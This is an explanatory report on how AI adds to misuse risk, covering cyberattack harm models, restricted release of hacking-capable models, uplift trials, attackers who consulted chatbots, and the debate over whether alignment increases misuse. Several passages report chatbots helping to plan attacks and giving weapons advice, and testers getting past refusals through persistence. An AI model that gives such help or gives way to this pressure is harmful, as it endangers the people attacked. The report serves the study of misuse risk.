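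BolNews' *Canada says hackers using AI tools breached government networks* reports a Reuters survey of 16 security, technology and insurance firms, many of which saw 30 to 100 per cent more breaches than a year earlier. When one company tried to pay a ransom, the criminal gang said it was too busy and asked the company to wait. If the story is typical, breaking into systems has become easier faster than the rest of the ransom business has. However, the survey is small, and the increase in breaches alone does not show how much AI contributed to it.

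### Does AI help the weak or the strong

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* estimates how much AI adds to the harm from nine kinds of attack, by attackers ranging from amateurs to national agencies. For each kind, the researchers estimated the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker per year, the chance of success and the damage per success, all with little or no AI. They took these figures from threat reports and past cases, and had an expert review each risk model. They then estimated how the figures would change as AI scored better on two hacking tests, and ran many random simulations to combine the uncertainties.

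With its 2025 abilities, AI increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. The increase was considerably larger for AI that could reliably complete every task in both tests. AI did not consistently help beginners more than experts, or the reverse. More attackers, more attempts, better odds of success and greater damage per attack all contributed to the increase, and none was the main cause.

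This is weak evidence that skill makes no difference. There are only nine scenarios, and they differ in target and method as well as in the attacker's skill, which could hide a real pattern. Nine human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario, a ransomware attack on a smaller company. For the other eight, the researchers asked language models to act as experts. In the scenario both groups assessed, the language models often gave lower estimates than the humans and were more certain of them. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. One of the two tests can also barely distinguish between new models now, because the best of them solve about 93 per cent of it.

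Anterola and colleagues reach a much clearer pattern, but mostly by assuming it. They start from an estimate that cybercrime does about $500 billion of damage a year, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divide this among ten kinds of attack and five tiers of attacker, then calculate the extra harm from public access to a model like Mythos Preview as

extra harm = q × N × P × h,

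which is the formula for expected harm multiplied by q, the proportion by which AI increases the present number of attempts, N. P is now the chance that one of the added attempts succeeds. The total is $67.9 billion a year. Nearly three-quarters comes from the two lowest tiers, whose crimes include password theft and email fraud. The two highest tiers add only $0.25 billion.

The top tiers contribute so little because the added attackers there are mostly newcomers with little skill. For attacks on critical infrastructure, Anterola and colleagues assume 60 attempts a year without AI, of which 10 per cent succeed, costing $3 billion each. AI adds 2 per cent more attempts, or 1.2 a year, but only one in 500 of these succeeds, which works out to about one extra success in 400 years.

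A beginner with a chatbot would probably fail against a power grid, but the formula counts only the added attempts and leaves the success rate of existing attackers unchanged. If AI raised that rate on critical infrastructure from 10 to 11 per cent, there would be 0.6 extra successes a year, 250 times as many as the newcomers achieve. By the paper's figures, damage without AI across the two highest tiers is $90 billion, so a 10 per cent relative improvement in existing attackers' success rate would add $9 billion, compared with $0.25 billion from the added attempts. Anthropic's espionage case suggests that skilled groups do use AI, but nobody has measured how much it improves their success rate, which may be the most important number in the model for catastrophic risk.

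Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that several other inputs are guesses. They set the figures for the ten kinds of attack to add up to $500 billion. Their baseline implies six successful $3 billion attacks on infrastructure every year and more than one national-scale attack as costly as NotPetya, which seems far too many given the historical record. They took the 60 per cent success rate for attacks on large companies directly from AISI's undefended range, but multiplying their own estimates for each phase of such an attack gives 8.4 per cent. They also leave out AI's help to defenders. If defensive AI prevented three-quarters of the extra harm from the two lowest tiers, the total would fall from $67.9 billion to $30.7 billion.

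Both models measure harm in money, not deaths. A hundred thousand frauds of $10,000 each add up to $1 billion, but they are not a catastrophe. If AI mainly increases the number of crimes like these, accessible hacking tools could make most people noticeably worse off while barely changing the chance that thousands of them die.

### Restricting the strongest models

A developer can't recall a program that people have already copied, but it can control who uses a model kept on its own computers, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Astra was OpenAI's first model to cross the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking, which covers AI that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Enterprise DNA's *OpenAI ships GPT-6 Astra* reports that vetted organisations in a cybersecurity programme called Daybreak got access first, followed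 by paying ChatGPT users. The public version has safeguards against hacking that the version AISI tested lacked.

Safeguards also hinder people who protect networks, since they need to find the same weaknesses as attackers. In August, days after delaying Astra, OpenAI gave vetted defenders a less restricted version of GPT-5.6 Sol, partly because many of them had complained that models refused their requests (Axios, *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*, 2026). The aim is for defenders to find and repair flaws before attackers have equally capable tools.

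Vetting probably works best against weak actors, who would struggle to pass as a security company. Anterola and colleagues assume it would exclude about 99 per cent of actors in the lowest tier and almost none in the highest, because states can set up convincing front companies. These percentages are guesses too, but the pattern is plausible. DNA screening is also less effective against stronger actors.

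The head start lasts until someone releases an open-weight model that is about as good. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, estimated this gap at 4 to 7 months for hacking, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June, performed about as well on separate problems as the best closed models of February, but on the ranges it only matched a model from the previous November. AISI considers the ranges weaker evidence because it has few of them.

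The next open-weight model narrowed the gap by one measure but not by others. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, completed the 32-step range in 1 of 10 attempts. Moonshot planned to release the model's weights by 27 July, less than four months after Mythos Preview first completed the range. But Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In a test of 41 known software flaws, it never gained full control of the target program, while the leading models did so for about half of the flaws. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

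Schneier thinks such measures could delay access by a few months at best. Haigh largely agrees about the length of the delay. He expects open models comparable to Astra during 2027, and he advises organisations to treat any assessment of their cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. Schneier also claims that smaller open models, especially several working together, are already as good as the leading models. AISI's tests contradict this for single models, but AISI did not test groups of them.

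A few months is enough time to repair many systems if their owners act. The NCSC wants them to install security updates within hours instead of days and to replace exposed systems that they can't update. The attacks of 2017 suggest that many may not act in time. The stolen tool exploited a flaw, and Microsoft had released an update to fix it about two months before WannaCry and more than three months before NotPetya. Many organisations had not installed the update everywhere by the time of either attack.

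## AI systems that supply the planning

The models that broke into AISI's hardest simulated network made their own plans and corrected them when something failed, in runs that typically cost less than $200. Planning and correcting mistakes also make a person good at pursuing goals.

An AI system that supplies the planning is an accessible tool that provides goal-seeking. Attackers who use one don't become better planners themselves, and they would lose the benefit if the supplier withdrew it, which fits the accessibility claim. But with the system's help they choose better plans and recover from more setbacks, so the resulting harm should resemble what the goal-seeking claim predicts, including more deaths from ordinary weapons. In the chain model, a tool that makes every step easier has the same effect as greater competence. Few earlier tools came close to doing this, but a general-purpose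 planner might.

### Information, planning and execution

In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, tested whether chatbots would help to plan attacks. Kevin Walsh, who directs its technology audits, compares chatbots to travel agents in Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours*. A chatbot can give basic help, such as saying when a museum opens, or it can plan a holiday, and an AI agent might one day book it.

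| Help | What the AI does | What the user still does | Claim it mostly supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Answers questions | Knows what to ask, judges the answers, makes the plan | Accessibility |
| Planning | Chooses a method, orders the steps, diagnoses failures | Carries out the steps | Goal-seeking |
| Execution | Carries out steps itself | Sets the goal and provides money, accounts or equipment | Accessibility, and goal-seeking too if the AI corrects its own mistakes |

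Information reduces the skill needed to use a tool, but it does little to fix a bad plan. Aum Shinrikyo could have had correct answers to every question about uranium and still wasted its time on a uranium project at an Australian sheep station, which a competent planner would have told the sect to drop.

A political group that asks an AI planner how to change a government's policy might also learn that killing civilians rarely wins concessions. Asking how to carry out a particular attack leaves no room for that answer.

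An AI system that carries out a plan can replace human helpers, who might refuse to take part or inform the police. So far, AI is much better at carrying out hacking tasks than most physical work. Walsh points out that a chatbot can't go to the shop for its user.

### How cheap planning has become

METR also measures time horizons, but its measure is the length of task that a model completes with 50 per cent success, while AISI uses 80 per cent. The horizon was about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and about 3.5 hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025. It was at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in March 2026. Since 2024 the horizon has doubled every three or four months, depending on the estimate. A correction in March 2026 lowered METR's figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent, which barely affects the trend.

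METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Those tasks also come mostly from software and similar work, where the goal is clear and a computer can score the result. An attack that kills thousands would probably involve physical materials and other people, with little feedback before the end. A 50 per cent success rate is also low for a long project. A model with one try at each of five tasks at the limit of its horizon would complete all five about 3 per cent of the time.

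Prices have also fallen quickly. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, November 2025) estimates that the price of a given level of performance on standard tests falls by a factor of five to ten each year. At that rate, work that costs $1,000 today would cost $100 to $200 in a year and $10 to $40 in two. The newest models can still be expensive to run, because developers spend some of the savings on more computing per task.

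In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by about four months in general ability, close to the lower end of AISI's estimate for hacking. Once open models catch up, an attacker can use a comparable planner that no company can monitor or cut off. Large open models need costly hardware, but users can rent it.

Anterola and colleagues represent the effect of wider or narrower access with a multiplier,

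harm under a release policy = s × harm with public access to a hosted model.

Here s is below 1 if the developer restricts access. It can exceed 1 for open weights, because users can copy the model, retrain it and remove its safeguards. Using one multiplier for everyone is a strong simplification, because a beginner who can only use a chat website may gain little from model weights, while a group that hosted services keep banning may gain a lot.

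### Proliferation by default

*AI and Cheap Weapons*, an online essay, argues that AI can help people design cheap and highly lethal weapons, and that the price of AI that can do so will keep falling. It concludes that unless governments intervene, the means of mass destruction will spread widely, an outcome it calls "proliferation by default".

Dangerous AI abilities can spread without anyone intending it. A model built for medical research may be able to help with biological weapons, and one built to test a company's security can also be used to attack that company. Developers therefore produce dangerous abilities while pursuing profitable ones, and those abilities spread when someone steals, sells or publishes the model.

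The premise about weapons is most plausible where a lack of expertise is what stops people. The essay makes an exception for nuclear weapons, because advice does not remove the cost of enriching uranium. It describes biological weapons as much more dependent on expertise, and cites Aum as a group that had money but did not understand its weapons. With better technical help, it claims, those weapons would have been "many orders of magnitude more lethal". The subway attack killed 13 people, so two orders of magnitude would mean 1,300 deaths and four would mean 130,000. The essay gives no calculation to support either figure. Aum also made its last batch in a hurry, which better advice would not have changed.

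There is good evidence that prices are falling, but many chatbots are already free, so price can hardly be what stops people from asking them about weapons. The more important obstacles are that models may be unable or refuse to help, and that users still need materials and practical skill. Price matters more for agents that work for days or attack many targets at once, as in hacking.

The argument is therefore that access could spread very quickly if one developer builds a model that gets ordinary people past the hardest step and another publishes an equally capable one a few months later. Current prices and time lags are little help in predicting whether anyone will build the first model. The essay also omits most of what defenders could do with the same models, though it predicts that attackers will have the advantage against old, poorly maintained computer systems.

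### Who gains from AI help

In several early experiments, AI helped the least skilled people most. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond) studied more than 5,000 customer-support workers and found that those with an AI assistant solved 15 per cent more problems per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled workers gained around 30 per cent, while the best workers got slightly faster but their quality fell a little. In a 2023 experiment with 758 management consultants, GPT-4 improved the work of below-average performers by 43 per cent and the work of the others by 17 per cent. But on a task chosen to be beyond GPT-4's ability, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer than those who didn't.

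Otis, Clarke and colleagues ran a trial in Kenya that gave small-business owners a GPT-4 adviser they could message on their phones. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* reports a very different result from this trial, with no clear effect on average. Owners whose businesses had been doing well before the trial improved their results by about 15 per cent, while those who had been doing badly did about 8 per cent worse. The two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they differed in which suggestions they chose and how they carried them out.

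The support workers had narrow problems and soon found out whether an answer worked, while the business owners had to decide what to do about an open-ended problem and might not discover a mistake for months. Planning an attack is more like running a business in these respects, which suggests that advice alone would help competent attackers most.

All of these studies used models from 2023 or earlier, so they are better evidence about people than about current AI. Results from newer models are mixed. METR found in early 2025 that AI tools made 16 experienced programmers 19 per cent slower, although the programmers thought they had become faster. In February 2026 it reported that newer tools probably speed such programmers up, but that it could no longer measure the effect well, partly because many of them didn't want to work without AI. The 2025 laboratory trial found no clear benefit for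 novices.

A medical experiment shows that people using a chatbot can do much worse than the chatbot does alone. Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave about 1,300 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems. The chatbots identified a relevant condition in 95 per cent of cases when given the full description. People who consulted the same chatbots did so in fewer than 35 per cent, no better than people who used other sources of their choice. Users left out important details and often did not act on correct suggestions.

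The user's judgement still matters when AI gives advice, but the kind of judgement needed may be different. Suppose a plan has six steps that must all be right, an AI system is right about each 90 per cent of the time, and the user alone is right 30 per cent of the time. Someone who always follows the AI succeeds 53 per cent of the time. Someone who chooses at random between the AI's answer and their own has a 60 per cent chance at each step and succeeds less than 5 per cent of the time, which is still 64 times the success rate of the user alone. In this example the user needs to know when to defer, which takes less expertise than making the plan.

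If an AI system also carries out the plan, the user needs even less judgement, because they have fewer chances to reject good advice. But they would still spoil the result by choosing a poor goal or describing the circumstances wrongly, and someone may have to check the AI's work, as the spies who used Claude did.

### Measuring harmful uplift

A model's test score does not show what a user can do with it, so Vaccaro and colleagues propose uplift trials with at least three conditions: people working without the AI, the AI working alone, and people working with the AI. Comparing the two groups of people gives the uplift ratio defined earlier. The AI-alone condition shows whether the user contributes anything, through a second ratio,

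S = performance of people with AI ÷ the better of people alone and AI alone.

A value of S above 1 means the user and the AI system do better together than either does alone. On the virology test described earlier, S would be about a half if the models the novices used were comparable to those tested alone. When S is that low, a system that stops consulting its user could be more dangerous than one that gives advice.

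Their review of nine public evaluations shows how little evidence there is. Five gave enough information to calculate an uplift ratio, and only one of the nine made its data public. Two studies published in 2024 found ratios of 0.94 and 1.15, neither distinguishable from no effect. In a 2025 trial by Anthropic, people wrote plans for acquiring biological weapons, and the ratio was 1.5 with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 2.5 with the newer Claude Opus 4. Only the Opus 4 result was statistically significant. This is some of the most direct evidence that AI improves planning, but Anthropic was testing its own models, the review found no sample size, and the trial scored written plans.

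Researchers can't ethically ask people to carry out an attack, so they must use harmless substitute tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest describing each task by features such as complexity, expertise and materials, then checking whether uplift on one task predicts uplift on similar ones. They suggest a minimum correlation of 0.25, which accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation, so a substitute could meet this threshold and still be a poor guide to the real danger.

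They also recommend choosing the smallest uplift that would be a safety concern, for example a fivefold one, and recruiting enough people to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting it. A fivefold threshold is too high for a single step, because 1.31-fold gains at each of six steps would multiply to about a fivefold gain overall.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, include outside access in a schematic formula for misuse:

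effective capability = f(user's capability, AI's capability, outside access).

Outside access covers what the user and the AI can reach, such as tools and data. The formula contains no measured values and does not assume that AI always helps. Its usefulness depends on f, which is unspecified. Suppose a weak user has a capability of 1, a strong user has 10 and the AI has 5. If capabilities add, the weak user's capability rises sixfold to 6, while the strong user's rises by half to 15. AI similarly helped weaker customer-support workers most. If capabilities multiply, both users become five times as capable, so the strong user gains 40 and the weak user gains 4. If the result can't exceed what outside access allows, a person without materials gains nothing in either case.

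### A trial that separates planning from tools

Most uplift studies give people an AI system that supplies both information and planning, then measure the combined effect. A trial with a harmless task could separate the effect of planning help from that of access to better tools. Participants with no experience might build a small weather station and keep it sending accurate readings from a field for two weeks. They would have to choose a design, obtain parts, assemble them and repair whatever broke.

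The researchers would randomly assign people to four groups. The first would get basic parts and a search engine. The second would also get an AI planner, which would help choose a design, sequence the steps and diagnose failures, but would not write software or order parts. The third would get ready-made modules that are easier to assemble, without the planner, and the fourth would get both the modules and the planner. The results might look like this, with invented numbers.

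| | Basic parts | Easier parts |
|---|---|---|
| No AI planner | 10% succeed | 30% succeed |
| AI planner | 20% succeed | 60% succeed |

In this example, planning help doubles the success rate and easier parts triple it, whether or not people have the other, so both together raise it sixfold. If the success rate in the group with both were well above 60 per cent, each kind of help would be making the other more valuable. A rate near 30 per cent would mean that the planner adds almost nothing once the parts are easy to use, as with Bostrom's "easy nukes".

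Judges could score the plans before building began, without knowing which group each participant was in. The researchers could also plant the same fault in every station and record who found it. Afterwards, everyone would try a different project without either kind of help. People who had used the AI should do better on this project only if they had learned to plan from it. Another group could use an agent that also ordered the parts and wrote the software, to measure the effect of help with execution.

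The trial would need to be large, because detecting a rise from 10 to 20 per cent with 95 per cent reliability takes roughly 325 people in each group, compared with about 30 for a rise from 10 to 50 per cent. It would also leave out secrecy and fear of arrest, which might make a planner more valuable to an attacker who can't ask anyone else for advice. But unlike studies of real attackers, it would compare people who had AI with similar people who didn't.

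### Attackers who consulted chatbots

Several attackers in 2025 and 2026 had used chatbots beforehand. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, describes two of them, a man who blew up a vehicle in Las Vegas and a Finnish 16-year-old who stabbed three classmates. Mother Jones' *Inside a mass shooter's harrowing history with ChatGPT* (2026) examines the chat history of a student charged with a shooting at Florida State University. He has pleaded not guilty. Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026) covers the shootings in Tumbler Ridge, Canada.

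| Attack | Main help from the chatbot | Deaths, excluding the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas, January 2025 | Information about explosives and avoiding the police | 0 |
| Florida State University, April 2025 | Information about guns, earlier shootings and the campus | 2 |
| Finnish school, May 2025 | Months of work on a manifesto and a plan | 0 |
| Tumbler Ridge, February 2026 | Technical advice about guns and parts for them | 8 |

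Most of this help was information. Broadband Breakfast's *ChatGPT Allegedly Advised Florida Gunman Where and When to Shoot Last Year* (2026) reports that Florida's attorney general opened a criminal investigation and accused ChatGPT of advising the gunman on when and where he would find more people. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given factual answers that were widely available on the internet and had not encouraged harm, according to The Western Journal's *ChatGPT Told Florida State Shooter that Killing Children Would Get Him* (2026). The gunman was a student and could probably have guessed when his own campus was busy. He also asked about one of his guns minutes before the attack, but the gun still failed.

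The Finnish case involved more planning, but the attacker used a knife and all three victims survived. In Tumbler Ridge, the chatbot helped with technical problems over several months, so it may have made more difference there. Nobody has publicly established that any of these attacks would have killed fewer people without AI. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, so some attackers will have consulted one even if it made no difference to their attacks.

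The conversations could also have affected intent. The Florida student sent more than 6,600 messages in a year, many of them about loneliness, suicide or extremist violence. ChatGPT suggested crisis lines and other support, but Mother Jones judges that this did little good. In Massachusetts, prosecutors say that a teenager charged with killing his mother and brother had asked ChatGPT for "theoretical ideas or fantasy stories" about killing his family (CP24, *Teen charged with murder of mother and brother used ChatGPT*, 2026). Such stories might strengthen a person's wish to commit violence without improving their plan.

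A hosted chatbot also creates a record that someone can act on. Eight months before the Tumbler Ridge shootings, OpenAI closed an account belonging to the attacker because of conversations about gun violence. Some employees urged the company to tell the police, but it decided not to, and the attacker used a second account. A human accomplice might have had similar doubts and the same chance to report them.

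### Whether a faithful assistant must serve malicious users

Alignment, in its narrow sense, means getting an AI system to try to do what its designers or users want. *Language Agents and Malevolent Design* (Yum 2024) discusses language agents, systems built around a language model that keep their goals and plans in ordinary language. Other philosophers had proposed that such agents would be easier to align. Yum replies that malicious people would then also find it easier to give AI destructive goals. He expects more people to build harmful systems as a result, and he thinks the damage will probably outweigh the benefits.

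Attackers value reliability for the same reasons anyone else does. A group may hesitate to use a powerful system that could misunderstand its orders. Yum suggests that members who can read the system's plans may feel confident enough to go ahead, even if their confidence is misplaced.

The obvious reply is that a well-designed system can refuse. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) makes this reply more precise. Alignment always has a target, which is the people whose goals the system serves. A system aligned only with its user doesn't protect anyone else from that user, but a system aligned with everyone whose interests matter morally should not help one person kill the rest. Alignment therefore doesn't have to increase misuse, but to the extent that a system refuses, it isn't following its user.

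They also distinguish between a system that shares a person's goals at one moment and one that keeps up as those goals change. An attacker with a long plan needs the second kind, because plans change. For a single catastrophic act, a brief period of obedience might be enough.

They think current alignment methods probably do increase misuse in practice. Training a model to be helpful and honest makes its answers more useful to everyone, including people who want to do harm. Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, but users can often get round this training with carefully worded prompts, and anyone with the weights can undo it with a little more training. Open weights therefore let users choose a new target for the model, as its designers did.

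Tests in 2026 showed that chatbots did not reliably refuse to help plan attacks. Researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN posed as 13-year-old boys planning violent attacks, and eight of the ten chatbots they tested helped in more than half of their responses, according to GMA News' *'Happy (and safe) shooting!'*. The GAO tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT with scenarios involving mass casualties or economic damage. All four at some point refused, removed information or suspended an account. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that investigators still got usable help from each in under 12 hours and judged the resulting plans largely viable.

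The GAO's result shows that determined users can get past refusals, but it doesn't measure uplift, because the investigators also drew on other sources and their own experience, and no comparison group planned the same attacks without AI. The GAO acknowledges that there were too few trials for statistical analysis. Persistence alone can defeat a safeguard that works most of the time. If a model refused nine requests in ten at random, someone who tried 20 times would have an 88 per cent chance of at least one answer. Suspending accounts makes each attempt take more effort, so it may deter an impulsive person more than a patient one.

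The philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, who helped to develop the proposal that Yum criticises, accepts that alignment may increase misuse.

In *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, his reply to Yum, he argues that the harms of solving alignment must be compared with what would happen without it. Many of the harms Yum lists, such as surveillance and cyberattacks, would become easier as AI improves whether or not anyone solves alignment. The list also omits the catastrophe that alignment is meant to prevent, in which people lose control of a powerful system.

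Suppose, with invented numbers, that an alignment method cuts the chance of such a catastrophe from 5 to 3 per cent but raises the chance of equally bad misuse from 1 to 2 per cent. The method is worth adopting even though it doubles the risk of misuse. Yum argues that misaligned systems often fail harmlessly, citing examples such as a comically mistranslated name. Kirk-Giannini answers that the worry about losing control is about capable systems that pursue the wrong goal competently, so the failures of simple systems offer little reassurance.
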